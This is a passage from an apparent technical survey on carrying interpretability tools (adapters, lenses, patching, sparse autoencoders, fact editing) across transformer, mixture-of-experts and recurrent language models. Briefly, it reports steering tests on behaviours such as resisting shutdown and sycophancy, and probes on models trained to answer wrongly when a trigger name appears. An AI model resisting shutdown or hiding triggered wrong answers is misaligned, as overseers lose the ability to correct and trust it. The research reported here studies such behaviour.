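Dependence on code layout is easiest to see in the adapters that map a model's code to a research tool. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* warns that models which look identical may call the small constant in the normalisation formula "variance_epsilon", "rms_norm_eps" or "eps". An adapter with the wrong name fails, even though the formula is the same. The guide also says that "almost every new model is a variant of an existing pattern" and recommends the Llama adapter as the starting point for models like Mistral, Qwen2, Gemma and OLMo. Architectural continuity therefore reduces the work of writing an adapter but doesn't eliminate it.

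According to Larson, the library supported roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. A family and an architecture may not be the same unit, so those two counts are only roughly comparable. The new list includes Mamba and some hybrid models, but Larson describes this support as a rough proof of concept.

Meyer requested money for two months of work to bring the new design to a test release, but the whole change took more than a year. Meyer later stepped back, and Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026, two months before the release. One commenter on Manifund counted more than 500 public code repositories that rely on the library, including some from the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Without a shared library, many of those projects would have had to adapt to new models separately.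 Nanda declared a conflict of interest when he funded the work because several of his projects would benefit from it.

### What the change meant for existing code

Most old TransformerLens code still runs, because the new system keeps the interface that Nanda designed and replaces the program underneath it. The migration guide lists the functions for running a model with hooks and for saving its activations as unchanged, and says there is no hard deadline for moving to the new system.

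The riskiest change produces no error message. HookedTransformer adjusted a model's weights as it loaded them, for example by merging the normalisation scales into the next matrix, which changes some of the model's internal values but not its predictions. TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the user runs an extra command to adjust them as before. A researcher who changes only the loading line could get different activations from the same model and prompt, and might mistake the difference for a finding.

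According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the project has deprecated HookedTransformer and will remove it in the next major version. The old hook names may disappear at the same time, since Larson lists them as a candidate for removal in version 4.0. The SAE on Neuronpedia is labeled with one of those names. If the names are removed, code that uses that label to look up the SAE's position will fail, even though the weights of GPT-2 and the SAE haven't changed.

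### Adapters written with AI

Porting is also becoming less work for people. In his release note, Larson said he was working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a tool that would generate the foundation of an adapter from a model's Hugging Face name. A mirror of the project's repository on GitCode, a code-hosting site, contains a later change called "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep", which added more than two dozen adapters, about as many as version 2.0 had model families. Its log lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author.

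A credit line doesn't specify how much of the work a person did. The log shows that testing adapters on full-sized models is still difficult. Contributors tested many of the adapters on tiny models, some with random weights, and marked the full-sized versions as unverified until someone with enough hardware could run them. MiniMax-M2, which has more than 100 billion parameters, is one example.

Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shows why such checks are necessary. Like Llama, it uses rotary positions, but it pairs neighbouring entries of a vector for rotation, while Llama pairs each entry in the first half with one in the second half. TransformerBridge recomputes attention itself in some cases, and its code for this used Llama's pairing. This changed ERNIE's output scores by as much as 13.6, easily enough to change its answer. The contributors fixed the error while writing the ERNIE adapter, and also found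 a related bug that affected the code for DeepSeek V3.

If AI keeps making adapters easier to write, checking them will become a larger part of the work of porting. Wrapping the original code has also created a new dependence on the names used in that code. An adapter fails if the part it points to is renamed, whereas HookedTransformer could keep working after a reorganisation of Hugging Face's library as long as it could still load the weights.

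### Three lenses on the residual stream

The argument from continuity applies most directly to methods, because a method can work on every model that performs a certain kind of computation. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, for example, all read the residual stream partway through a model and estimate which token the model will predict next.

At the end of a model with L blocks, the final layer normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix U to get a score for each possible token. Since the blocks only add to the stream, the final vector equals the vector after block ℓ plus everything that later blocks contribute:

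$$\text{scores} = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_L), \qquad x_L = x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{attn}_k + \mathrm{ff}_k\right)$$

The logit lens, from 2020, simply leaves out the sum:

$$\text{logit lens:}\quad U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at block ℓ. For a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, a researcher can see at which block "Paris" becomes the top prediction. This works only when early and late blocks use roughly the same directions to represent the same things, which residual connections make more likely. When the directions differ, the early readings can be nonsense.

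The tuned lens, from 2023, tries to correct for this. It adds a trained affine map for each block, which estimates what the remaining blocks usually do:

$$\text{tuned lens:}\quad U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell\,x_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Researchers choose A and b so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible over a large body of text. The TransformerLens project description lists the tuned lens paper among research that involved the library, so here a shared tool helped produce a new method.

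The Jacobian lens takes its map from the model's derivatives. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in the vector at block ℓ changes the final vector:

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{attn}_k + \mathrm{ff}_k\right)$$

In its simplest form, the lens replaces A with this matrix, which researchers can average over many prompts:

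$$\text{Jacobian lens:}\quad U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\,x_\ell)$$

The identity matrix I comes directly from the residual connection. If the outputs of later blocks didn't depend on the vector at block ℓ, the Jacobian would equal I, and the Jacobian lens would give the same reading as the logit lens.

Barez and colleagues give each of the three lenses its own section in their 2026 survey, six years after the first lens appeared. Since then, developers have changed the position signals, the feed-forward layers and most forms of attention, but none of these changes affects the formulas above, so continuity in the rest of the transformer has kept the lenses usable.

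The lenses differ in how much they depend on a checkpoint. The logit lens has no trained parts of its own, so it works on a new model immediately. A tuned lens needs new training for each checkpoint, and it is big for large models. Kimi K3's vectors have 7,168 entries, so a full map would need about 51 million numbers per layer, or 4.8 billion for all 93 layers. The Jacobian lens needs no training, but its derivatives have to be recomputed for each checkpoint, which requires access to the weights and a lot of computation.

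All three depend most on the plain additive stream, which Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 have changed. A logit lens applied to Kimi K3's running sum would decode only what the layers had added since the last reset, so a researcher would first have to combine that sum with the stored summaries of earlier blocks. In DeepSeek-V4, a researcher would have to merge the parallel copies of the stream. Neither change seems to rule out the logit lens, but the formula no longer works as written.

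Attention maps and probing, two older methods, suggest that the methods that require the least of a model last longest. Attention maps, which display how strongly each token draws on the others, became popular in about 2019, when transformers made attention weights available. Critics soon disputed whether the weights explain a model's behaviour, as Barez and colleagues recount, and many hybrid models now have layers without such weights. Researchers were already publishing probing studies in 2015, two years before the transformer, and the method flourished between 2016 and 2019. Probing needs only vectors and labelled examples, so researchers can use it on any model whose activations they can read.

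### From image networks to transformers

Research on what happens inside neural networks has already switched architectures once. Much of the early work was on convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Around 2020, researchers shifted their focus to transformers and language.

Barez and colleagues trace the modern work on image networks to a study from 2014 by Zeiler and Fergus, which found that early layers of a network detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. In 2017, Chris Olah and others developed feature visualisation further. This technique searches for the image that most strongly activates a chosen neuron:

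$$\text{image}^{*} = \arg\max_{\text{image}}\ \big[\,\text{activation}_i(\text{image}) - \lambda\,R(\text{image})\,\big]$$

R penalises noisy, unnatural images, and λ sets how heavily. The search adjusts the pixels a little at a time in whatever direction raises the activation.

In 2018, Google researchers released Lucid, an open-source library for feature visualisation written for the first version of the programming framework TensorFlow. They never moved it to TensorFlow 2, and other programmers rebuilt its main functions for PyTorch, the framework that most researchers now use. The change of framework was enough to make Lucid obsolete, even for people who still wanted to study the same image networks rather than transformers.

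Feature visualisation carried over poorly to language models. Pixels can change gradually, but there is nothing halfway between one word and another, so the same search on text tends to get stuck or produce gibberish. Researchers who study language models still ask what a feature responds to, but they more often answer by collecting real passages that activate it strongly. Neuronpedia's page for the GPT-2 SAE does this with 24,576 prompts from a web-text dataset, and adds explanations by GPT models.

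The ideas in the 2020 Circuits work lasted better. Olah and his co-authors proposed that a network consists of meaningful features, which the weights connect into circuits, small algorithms that people can understand. They could often treat a single neuron in an image network as a feature. This seldom works in language models, so researchers replaced neurons with SAE directions and kept the rest of the idea. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model in attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling to the public.

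The specific findings about vision models did not apply to language models. Knowing how a circuit detects curves in photographs doesn't explain how a language model chooses a pronoun. Researchers had to discover the mechanisms of language models from scratch, though they had a much better idea of what to look for.

Some of the ideas are far older than either architecture. SAEs build on sparse coding, which researchers introduced in the 1990s to study vision. Hinton wrote in 1986 about networks that spread a concept across many units. Barez and colleagues count much of this earlier work as part of the field's history, although the term "mechanistic interpretability" came later.

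One change of architecture is a small sample, and it is easier to remember the ideas that survived than the ones people dropped. A broad idea can also survive by being vague. "Networks contain circuits" is compatible with almost any architecture, whereas a library or a sparse autoencoder either works or fails. Some of the continuity may also come from the people involved. Chris Olah and Shan Carter wrote about circuits in image networks in 2020, and both co-wrote the 2025 work on Claude.

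## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model changes only the feed-forward layer of the transformer block, a much smaller change than the move from image networks to language models. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) trace the modern version of the idea to a paper by Noam Shazeer and others from 2017, the same year as the transformer. Tools that only read the residual stream are hardly affected, but activation patching becomes harder to interpret, and the largest MoE models are too big for most researchers to run.

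### How the layer works

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given block. An MoE layer replaces it with many experts and a router, which handle each token in three steps:

1. The router multiplies the normalised vector u = Norm(x) by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into positive weights g.
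3. The chosen experts each process u, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream.

$$s = W_{\text{router}}\,u, \qquad T = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } s_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(u)$$

Many models compute the weights with a softmax. Some, including DeepSeek's, also have a shared expert that processes every token.

The mixture-of-experts design lets developers add parameters without adding nearly as much computation per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in the *DeepSeek-V4* report, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token.

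### What tools can still read

An MoE layer reads a vector from the residual stream and adds a vector back, just as a dense layer does. A probe, logit lens or SAE on the residual stream therefore attaches in the same place and works the same way, whichever experts produced the vector. TransformerLens' *supported_architectures package* has adapters for several MoE models, including Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek V3.

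Lasy and colleagues used SAEs to study the router in gpt-oss-20b, an open MoE model from OpenAI. They took the SAE features active on a token and predicted which experts the router would choose, with an average F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Predictions were weaker at the layer where the SAE reconstructed the activations worst, so the usual concerns about SAE quality still apply.

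DeepSeek-V4's parallel residual streams, which are unrelated to its experts, complicate the use of these tools. Researchers can still access the activations. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes recordings at 86 points in the 43-layer Flash version, which has four streams.

### When a patch changes the route

Activation patching is harder because a patch changes which experts the later layers choose. This is the rerouting that Barez and colleagues describe. A small example with invented numbers shows how to separate the patch's own effect from the effect of rerouting. Suppose the activation is two numbers, (a, b), and a later MoE layer has two experts and uses one per token, with a weight of 1. The example omits normalisation for simplicity.

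- The router picks expert 1 if a is larger than b, and expert 2 otherwise.
- Expert 1 outputs (2a, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 5b).
- The layer adds the output to the activation, and the model's score for some answer is the sum of the two resulting numbers.

The original activation is (3, 2), and the patch changes the 3 to a 1.

| Run | Activation | Expert | After the layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
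| Original | (3, 2) | 1 | (9, 2) | 11 |
| Patched, router free to choose | (1, 2) | 2 | (1, 12) | 13 |
| Patched, expert 1 held fixed | (1, 2) | 1 | (3, 2) | 5 |

A researcher who compared only the first two runs would conclude that lowering a raises the score by 2. The third run, which forces the layer to use the expert from the original run, shows that lowering a reduces the score by 6 as long as the expert stays the same. The switch to expert 2 then adds 8:

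$$\underbrace{13 - 11}_{\text{total: } +2} = \underbrace{(5 - 11)}_{\text{patch: } -6} + \underbrace{(13 - 5)}_{\text{rerouting: } +8}$$

This split depends on the order of the steps. If the researcher switches experts before patching, expert 2 turns (3, 2) into (3, 12), for a score of 15. Rerouting then accounts for +4 and the patch for −2. The total stays the same but both parts change, so a paper that reports "the effect of the patch" should state which experts were running.

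Which run to trust depends on the question. Free routing shows what the model would do with the changed value. Fixed routing shows how the change acts through the original experts, but it makes expert 1 process an activation that the router would never have sent to it. Reporting both takes only one more run. The problem doesn't arise in DeepSeek-V4's first few layers, where a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so changing the activations can't affect the choice.

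Rerouting is a bigger problem for gradient-based attribution, which estimates the effects of many patches from the model's derivatives instead of running each patch. In the example, the score is 3a + b while expert 1 is active, so the estimated effect of lowering a by 2 is −6. This is exactly the effect with routing fixed, but the real effect, which includes rerouting, is positive.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, found the same pattern in two real models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. They replaced active experts with inactive ones and measured how much the gap between the reference answer's score and a strong competitor's score changed. Swapping experts disturbs the later routers in the same way as a standard activation patch, although it is a different intervention.

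On 24 questions, a gradient method with second derivatives estimated the effects of interventions with an average error of 0.055 for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma, in the units of the model's output scores. When Xu and colleagues forced the later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. The effects kept more than 90 percent of their original average size, so rerouting changed the typical effect only a little but caused almost all of the method's error. Calculating derivatives at twenty points instead of five barely helped, because derivatives don't capture the jump between experts that causes the error.

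Their own method adds an estimate of which experts the later layers will switch to. Across three sets of questions, it cut the error by 60 to 63 percent on Qwen and 22 to 47 percent on Gemma. But it currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly, so a researcher with only a few patches to test is better off running them.

### More parts to search

MoE layers give researchers many more components to consider when they look for circuits. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 MoE layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts, where a dense model of the same depth would have 48 feed-forward layers. The number of possible combinations is far larger, as the binomial coefficient shows:

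$$\text{possible expert sets per layer} = \binom{N}{k}$$

| Model | Experts per layer (N) | Chosen per token (k) | Possible sets per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 410 trillion |

A token could in principle take about 10^583 different paths through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Researchers don't have to search them all, because on any one prompt each token takes a single path through 384 experts. But it is difficult to generalise from one prompt, because a circuit found there may run through different experts on the next, even if the model is doing much the same thing.

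Testing experts one at a time also misses how they interact. For each of their 24 questions, Xu and colleagues measured the effects of 32 combinations of two or three replacements. Adding up the effects of single replacements identified only 69 percent of the five most influential combinations on Qwen and 77 percent on Gemma.

How far a circuit can be narrowed down seems to vary between models. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They added noise to the vectors for the subject, which weakened the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They then restored the clean output of a single MoE layer. They tested the result on 128 new facts per model.

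In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 increased the preference for the right answer by 0.90, and restoring only expert 69's contribution produced about half of that increase. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 gave an increase of 0.46, but the most promising single expert contributed only 0.10, less than the other active expert did on average. Restoring both active experts reproduced the layer's effect. The same experiment in a dense model would have stopped at the layer, because dense models have no separate experts to restore.

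Lu and colleagues avoided part of the rerouting problem by measuring each expert's contribution under the router's original selections, without rerouting to a replacement. They caution that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the number of experts.

### Do experts have readable jobs?

MoE models would be easier to interpret than dense ones if each expert did one recognisable job, and researchers could label experts instead of training SAEs. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) make this case in *The Expert Strikes Back*, based on 12 models. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX typesetting code, by training simple classifiers that used only a few neurons as input.

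Classifiers using just one neuron from an MoE model often did almost as well as those using many, while one-neuron classifiers for dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in MoE models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also beat a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

However, the method probably makes MoE models look better than they are. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each, so it had 1,024 chances to contain a good set of neurons, while a dense model has one per layer. The MoE classifiers also received only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert. The results show that many concepts have a clean neuron somewhere in the model, but they are weaker evidence about a typical neuron.

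Toy models suggest why experts might be less entangled. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025), small networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. A dense network packed several features into each dimension. Networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts packed fewer into each, and fewer still with more experts. Features in different experts can't interfere when only one of those experts is running. The dense network reconstructed the features more accurately, though the gap shrank with more experts.

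The evidence on whole experts is more mixed. Herbst and colleagues used one language model to label experts from the passages where each contributed most, and a second to pick out new examples using those labels. Most experts scored above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE, for instance, closes brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues tested labels made by the same method and got average scores of only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

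Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a model that always answered yes would score 0.67. The same model would score 0.26 on the test used by Lasy and colleagues, which had 15 positives and 85 negatives. The labels are also based on an expert's strongest activations, which may represent only a small part of what it does.

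Lasy and colleagues found that this part can be very small. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them by topic into about 50 groups. If an expert had a single subject, its features would all fall into one group. Instead, they spanned an average of 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random features. One expert responded both to C and C++ programming directives and to herbs and spices. Descriptions built from SAE features did better than the earlier labels, scoring 0.49 and 0.60, but still left a lot unexplained.

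Both sides may be partly right. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined neurons inside the experts of six models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They selected the 6.25 percent of neurons most important for subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples on different subjects. Neurons that mattered to only one subject were concentrated in a minority of experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. Specialisation by subject is therefore much clearer in the neurons than in the experts.

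In the same study, Zhou and colleagues followed three open model families through training and compared neighbouring checkpoints. The ranking of neurons by importance hardly changed during the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, with correlations above 0.99. A list of important neurons for a base model should therefore remain a good starting point for its chat version, although a neuron can stay important while responding to different things.

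### Dictionaries that follow the router

An SAE on the residual stream receives the experts' outputs only after the layer has added them together. To study the experts separately, Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one block of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects an expert, that expert's dictionary becomes active.

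After training on 10 million tokens, these dictionaries explained 52 percent of the variance in the experts' outputs. Dictionaries of the same total size explained 48 percent when they were assigned by the expert's rank in the router's scores instead of its identity. Bistras and Johnson also trained transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through a small number of features. Transcoders assigned by identity explained 43 percent, compared with 35 percent for those assigned by rank.

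Some of this advantage is built in. Each expert can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions in the stream, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down the output. Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether the features mean anything to people, and they didn't compare their dictionaries with an ordinary SAE on the combined output. Size is also a problem, since the dictionaries for one block have about 370 million parameters and covering all thirty would take about 11 billion, over 40 percent of the model's size.

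### Weights that do not fit

MoE layers save computation but not memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaves 97 percent of its parameters unused on any one token, but the next token may need any of them, so all the weights have to be available:

$$\text{memory for weights} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

At 4 bits per parameter, the format DeepSeek uses for most of its experts, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 0.8 terabytes. That fills ten 80-gigabyte GPUs without leaving memory for processing tokens. At 16 bits, they would fill forty. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits.

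This already limits what researchers study. Herbst and colleagues expected their findings to hold for DeepSeek V3 but did not test it because they lacked enough GPU memory. Most experiments in this section used models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. Low precision may add to the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues ran their main tests at 32 bits and saw smaller gains at 16, so their correction may not work as well on 4-bit experts.

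A company can spread the cost of an MoE model's memory over thousands of customers who use the same copy. A researcher with a few hundred prompts can spread it only by sharing a hosted copy with many other researchers, and that copy must let them read and edit activations. For the largest MoE models, shared hardware may therefore be a better investment than another software library.

### A change that most tools can absorb

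On this evidence, existing tools can handle MoE models, except that patching needs an extra run with the routing fixed. Probes, lenses and residual-stream SAEs are no more tied to a checkpoint than in a dense model. Tools that treat the feed-forward layer as one component still run, and researchers can extend them to individual experts, as Lu and colleagues did.

Gradient-based attribution is the exception, because it assumes that small changes add up smoothly, and a router breaks that assumption. It is also the tool researchers would most want for searching thousands of experts. Until someone finds a way to make the correction with less compute, researchers looking for circuits in a large MoE model will have to choose between estimates that miss the effects of rerouting and a very large number of direct tests.

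## State-space and linear-attention models

State-space and linear-attention layers replace attention with a recurrent state, unlike mixture-of-experts models, which keep it. The attention weights that some tools read therefore no longer exist. Tools that work on the residual stream have mostly carried over to these models, but those that trace information between tokens have done so only partly, and some need a new design.

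### A memory of fixed size

Softmax attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the model has to store all the earlier keys and values. Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalisation, which leaves the plain product of query and key as the weight. The sum can then be rearranged:

$$\sum_{s \le t}(q_t \cdot k_s)\,v_s = S_t^{\top} q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

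S is a matrix that starts at zero and stays the same size however long the text gets. Once the model has added a token's key and value to S, it can discard them. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models with a billion parameters and a context of about 8,000 tokens, the transformer's cache takes up 256 MiB, while the state of Mamba, a recurrent model, takes up 13.4 MiB.

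The plain sum has no way to forget or correct anything. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, uses the gated delta rule instead:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

- The forget gate α, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the memory.
- The term with k kᵀ finds what the memory already holds under the new token's key and removes a share β of it.
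- The last term writes the new value under that key, with the same strength β.

The model computes α and β from the current token, so it can learn when to forget and when to overwrite.

Suppose keys have two entries, values have one, and the memory is (3, 5). It returns 3 for the key (1, 0) and 5 for the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value 7. Linear attention adds the 7 to the 3, giving (10, 5). The delta rule with α = β = 1 replaces the 3 with the 7, giving (7, 5). If α is 0.5 and β is still 1, the other entry is also halved, giving (7, 2.5).

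The two entries in this example stay separate because their keys are at right angles. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's memory is a 128 by 128 matrix, so it can hold at most 128 keys that are all at right angles to each other, and any further key overlaps with those already stored. Softmax attention doesn't have this limit because it stores every token separately.

Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, uses a simpler rule. It splits each token's vector into many channels, and each channel has its own small state h:

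$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t$$

A controls how much of the old state is kept, B how the input x enters the state, and C how the layer reads it. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, which causes a surprising amount of trouble for research tools.

### How hybrids combine the two

Most recurrent layers in large models are in hybrids, which keep some softmax attention for exact recall. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four families of public hybrids. Bae and colleagues mention the ratio of recurrent to attention layers in Jamba, an earlier hybrid.

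| Model family | Recurrent layers | Where softmax attention comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | One layer after every three recurrent layers |
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | Layers of latent attention at regular intervals |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | A few layers, partly at uneven intervals |
| Zamba2 | Mamba-2 | A transformer block with shared weights, inserted at regular intervals |
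| Jamba | Mamba | About one layer for every seven recurrent layers |

Published ratios aren't always comparable because researchers calculate them differently. Su and colleagues divide total layers by softmax layers, so they call Qwen3.5 a 4:1 model, while others would call it 3:1. Either way, a tool that displays attention weights has nothing to display in three-quarters of Qwen3.5's layers. Some hybrids, such as Falcon-H1 and Hymba, run both mechanisms side by side in the same layer, so attention weights would show only part of what the layer does.

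Developers have an incentive to favour their own designs, so controlled comparisons are more useful than release announcements. Bae and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of the two with up to 3 billion parameters. The hybrids scored up to 2.9 percent higher than the pure designs on standard tests and were better at retrieving details from long texts. These models are much smaller than the ones companies sell, so the comparison is stronger evidence for mixing layer types than for any particular product.

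A developer can also replace the attention in a trained transformer. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple (2026) did this with Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters. They trained a linear form of attention to imitate the original, then used it as the starting point for a Mamba-like layer, and left the rest of each block in place. The new model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14.01, against 13.86 for the original. It did worse on some tasks that require recalling details from the prompt, which is consistent with the limited capacity of a fixed-size memory.

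### Attention weights inside a recurrence

A recurrent layer has no attention weights, but a researcher can calculate something similar. Replacing h in the Mamba formula with its own earlier values, again and again, gives every earlier input its own coefficient:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\,x_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = C_t \cdot (A_t \odot A_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot A_{s+1} \odot B_s)$$

C acts as the query and B as the key, and the A's weaken the connection further with each token in between. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), by Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, treats these coefficients as attention maps. The maps from a Mamba model with 130 million parameters looked similar to those from Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. In both models, connections between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers.

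The same substitution works for the gated delta rule:

$$a_{t,s} = \beta_s\; q_t^{\top} M_t M_{t-1} \cdots M_{s+1}\,k_s, \qquad M_r = \alpha_r\,(I - \beta_r k_r k_r^{\top})$$

Here a token between s and t can erase part of what token s wrote, if their keys are similar.

These rewritings are exact, but the coefficients are harder to use than softmax weights. They can be negative and don't sum to one, so a researcher can't read them as shares of the model's attention. Mamba also produces far more maps, because every channel has its own. The 130-million-parameter model has 1,536 channels in each of its 24 layers, or 36,864 maps, while Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads, each with one map. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025), which uses a version of Mamba for images, presents the larger number as an advantage because it allows finer tracking of influence between tokens.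 But 36,864 maps are too many to inspect individually, so a researcher has to average them or select some.

The convolution mixes information from the immediately preceding tokens into x before the recurrence, so a large coefficient for one token may actually reflect information from a token just before it.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose ran one of the first broad tests of whether interpretability tools built for transformers work on recurrent models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), they tried steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes on Mamba and RWKV.

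Researchers tested steering with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as accepting correction or resisting being shut down. They took the average activation when the model gave the answer that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average for the opposite answer, and added the difference to the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data. Steering hardly affected sycophancy in either model. The figures for both models come from the best layer for each behaviour, so steering at a typical layer would have less effect.

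Paulo and colleagues also added a steering vector to the recurrent state, which isn't possible in a transformer. A single edit just before the answer began made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change to the stream already alters the state.

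The tuned lens worked much as it does in transformers. In three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. Mamba has the plain residual stream that the lens formulas require, so the formulas fit Mamba better than Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 is closer to a transformer in other ways.

Paulo and colleagues tested probes on a harder task, using models trained to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and right answers when it contained "Alice". Probes trained on easy "Alice" questions could still pick out the right answers to hard "Bob" questions, scoring above 70 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Probes on the transformer gave similar results.

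### Do the same features appear?

These tests show that the methods run and give sensible results on recurrent models, but not that researchers will find the same things in them as in transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested for this similarity by training SAEs with 24,576 features each on every layer of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and the 130-million-parameter Mamba. They ran both models on a million tokens of text and, for every Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

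| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with a second set of SAEs | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Pythia, which uses attention, and Mamba, which uses a recurrence instead. The change in architecture made little difference to the features beyond that made by a change of random seed. When they compared individual neurons, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

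The comparison slightly favours Mamba. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the second Pythia. The average also depends heavily on simple features. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, whereas more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Correlated activity is also a looser test than the one Paulo and Belrose used, which required features to match in direction. Most features failed that test even between two SAEs trained on the same model.

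Even so, the result weakens the argument from continuity. An SAE has to be retrained for any model with a separate training history, even another transformer, and at this size, moving to Mamba adds little to that work.

### Finding and editing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. They ran Mamba on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", ran it again with Pelé in place of Jordan, and copied activations from the first run into the second to see which ones brought back "basketball". Across 400 facts, the effect was strongest at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Researchers had already seen this pattern in transformers.

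The parts responsible for recalling a fact were harder to separate in Mamba. In a transformer, the feed-forward layers affect recall at the subject's name, and attention affects it at the end of the prompt. Mamba merges the two kinds of layer into one block, and Sharma and colleagues found no component that had a strong effect at the name and little effect later in the prompt.

This made it less obvious where to edit a fact. The editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a table that returns a value v for a key k. It makes a small change Δ so that the key for one subject returns a new value:

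$$(W + \Delta)\,k_* \approx v_*$$

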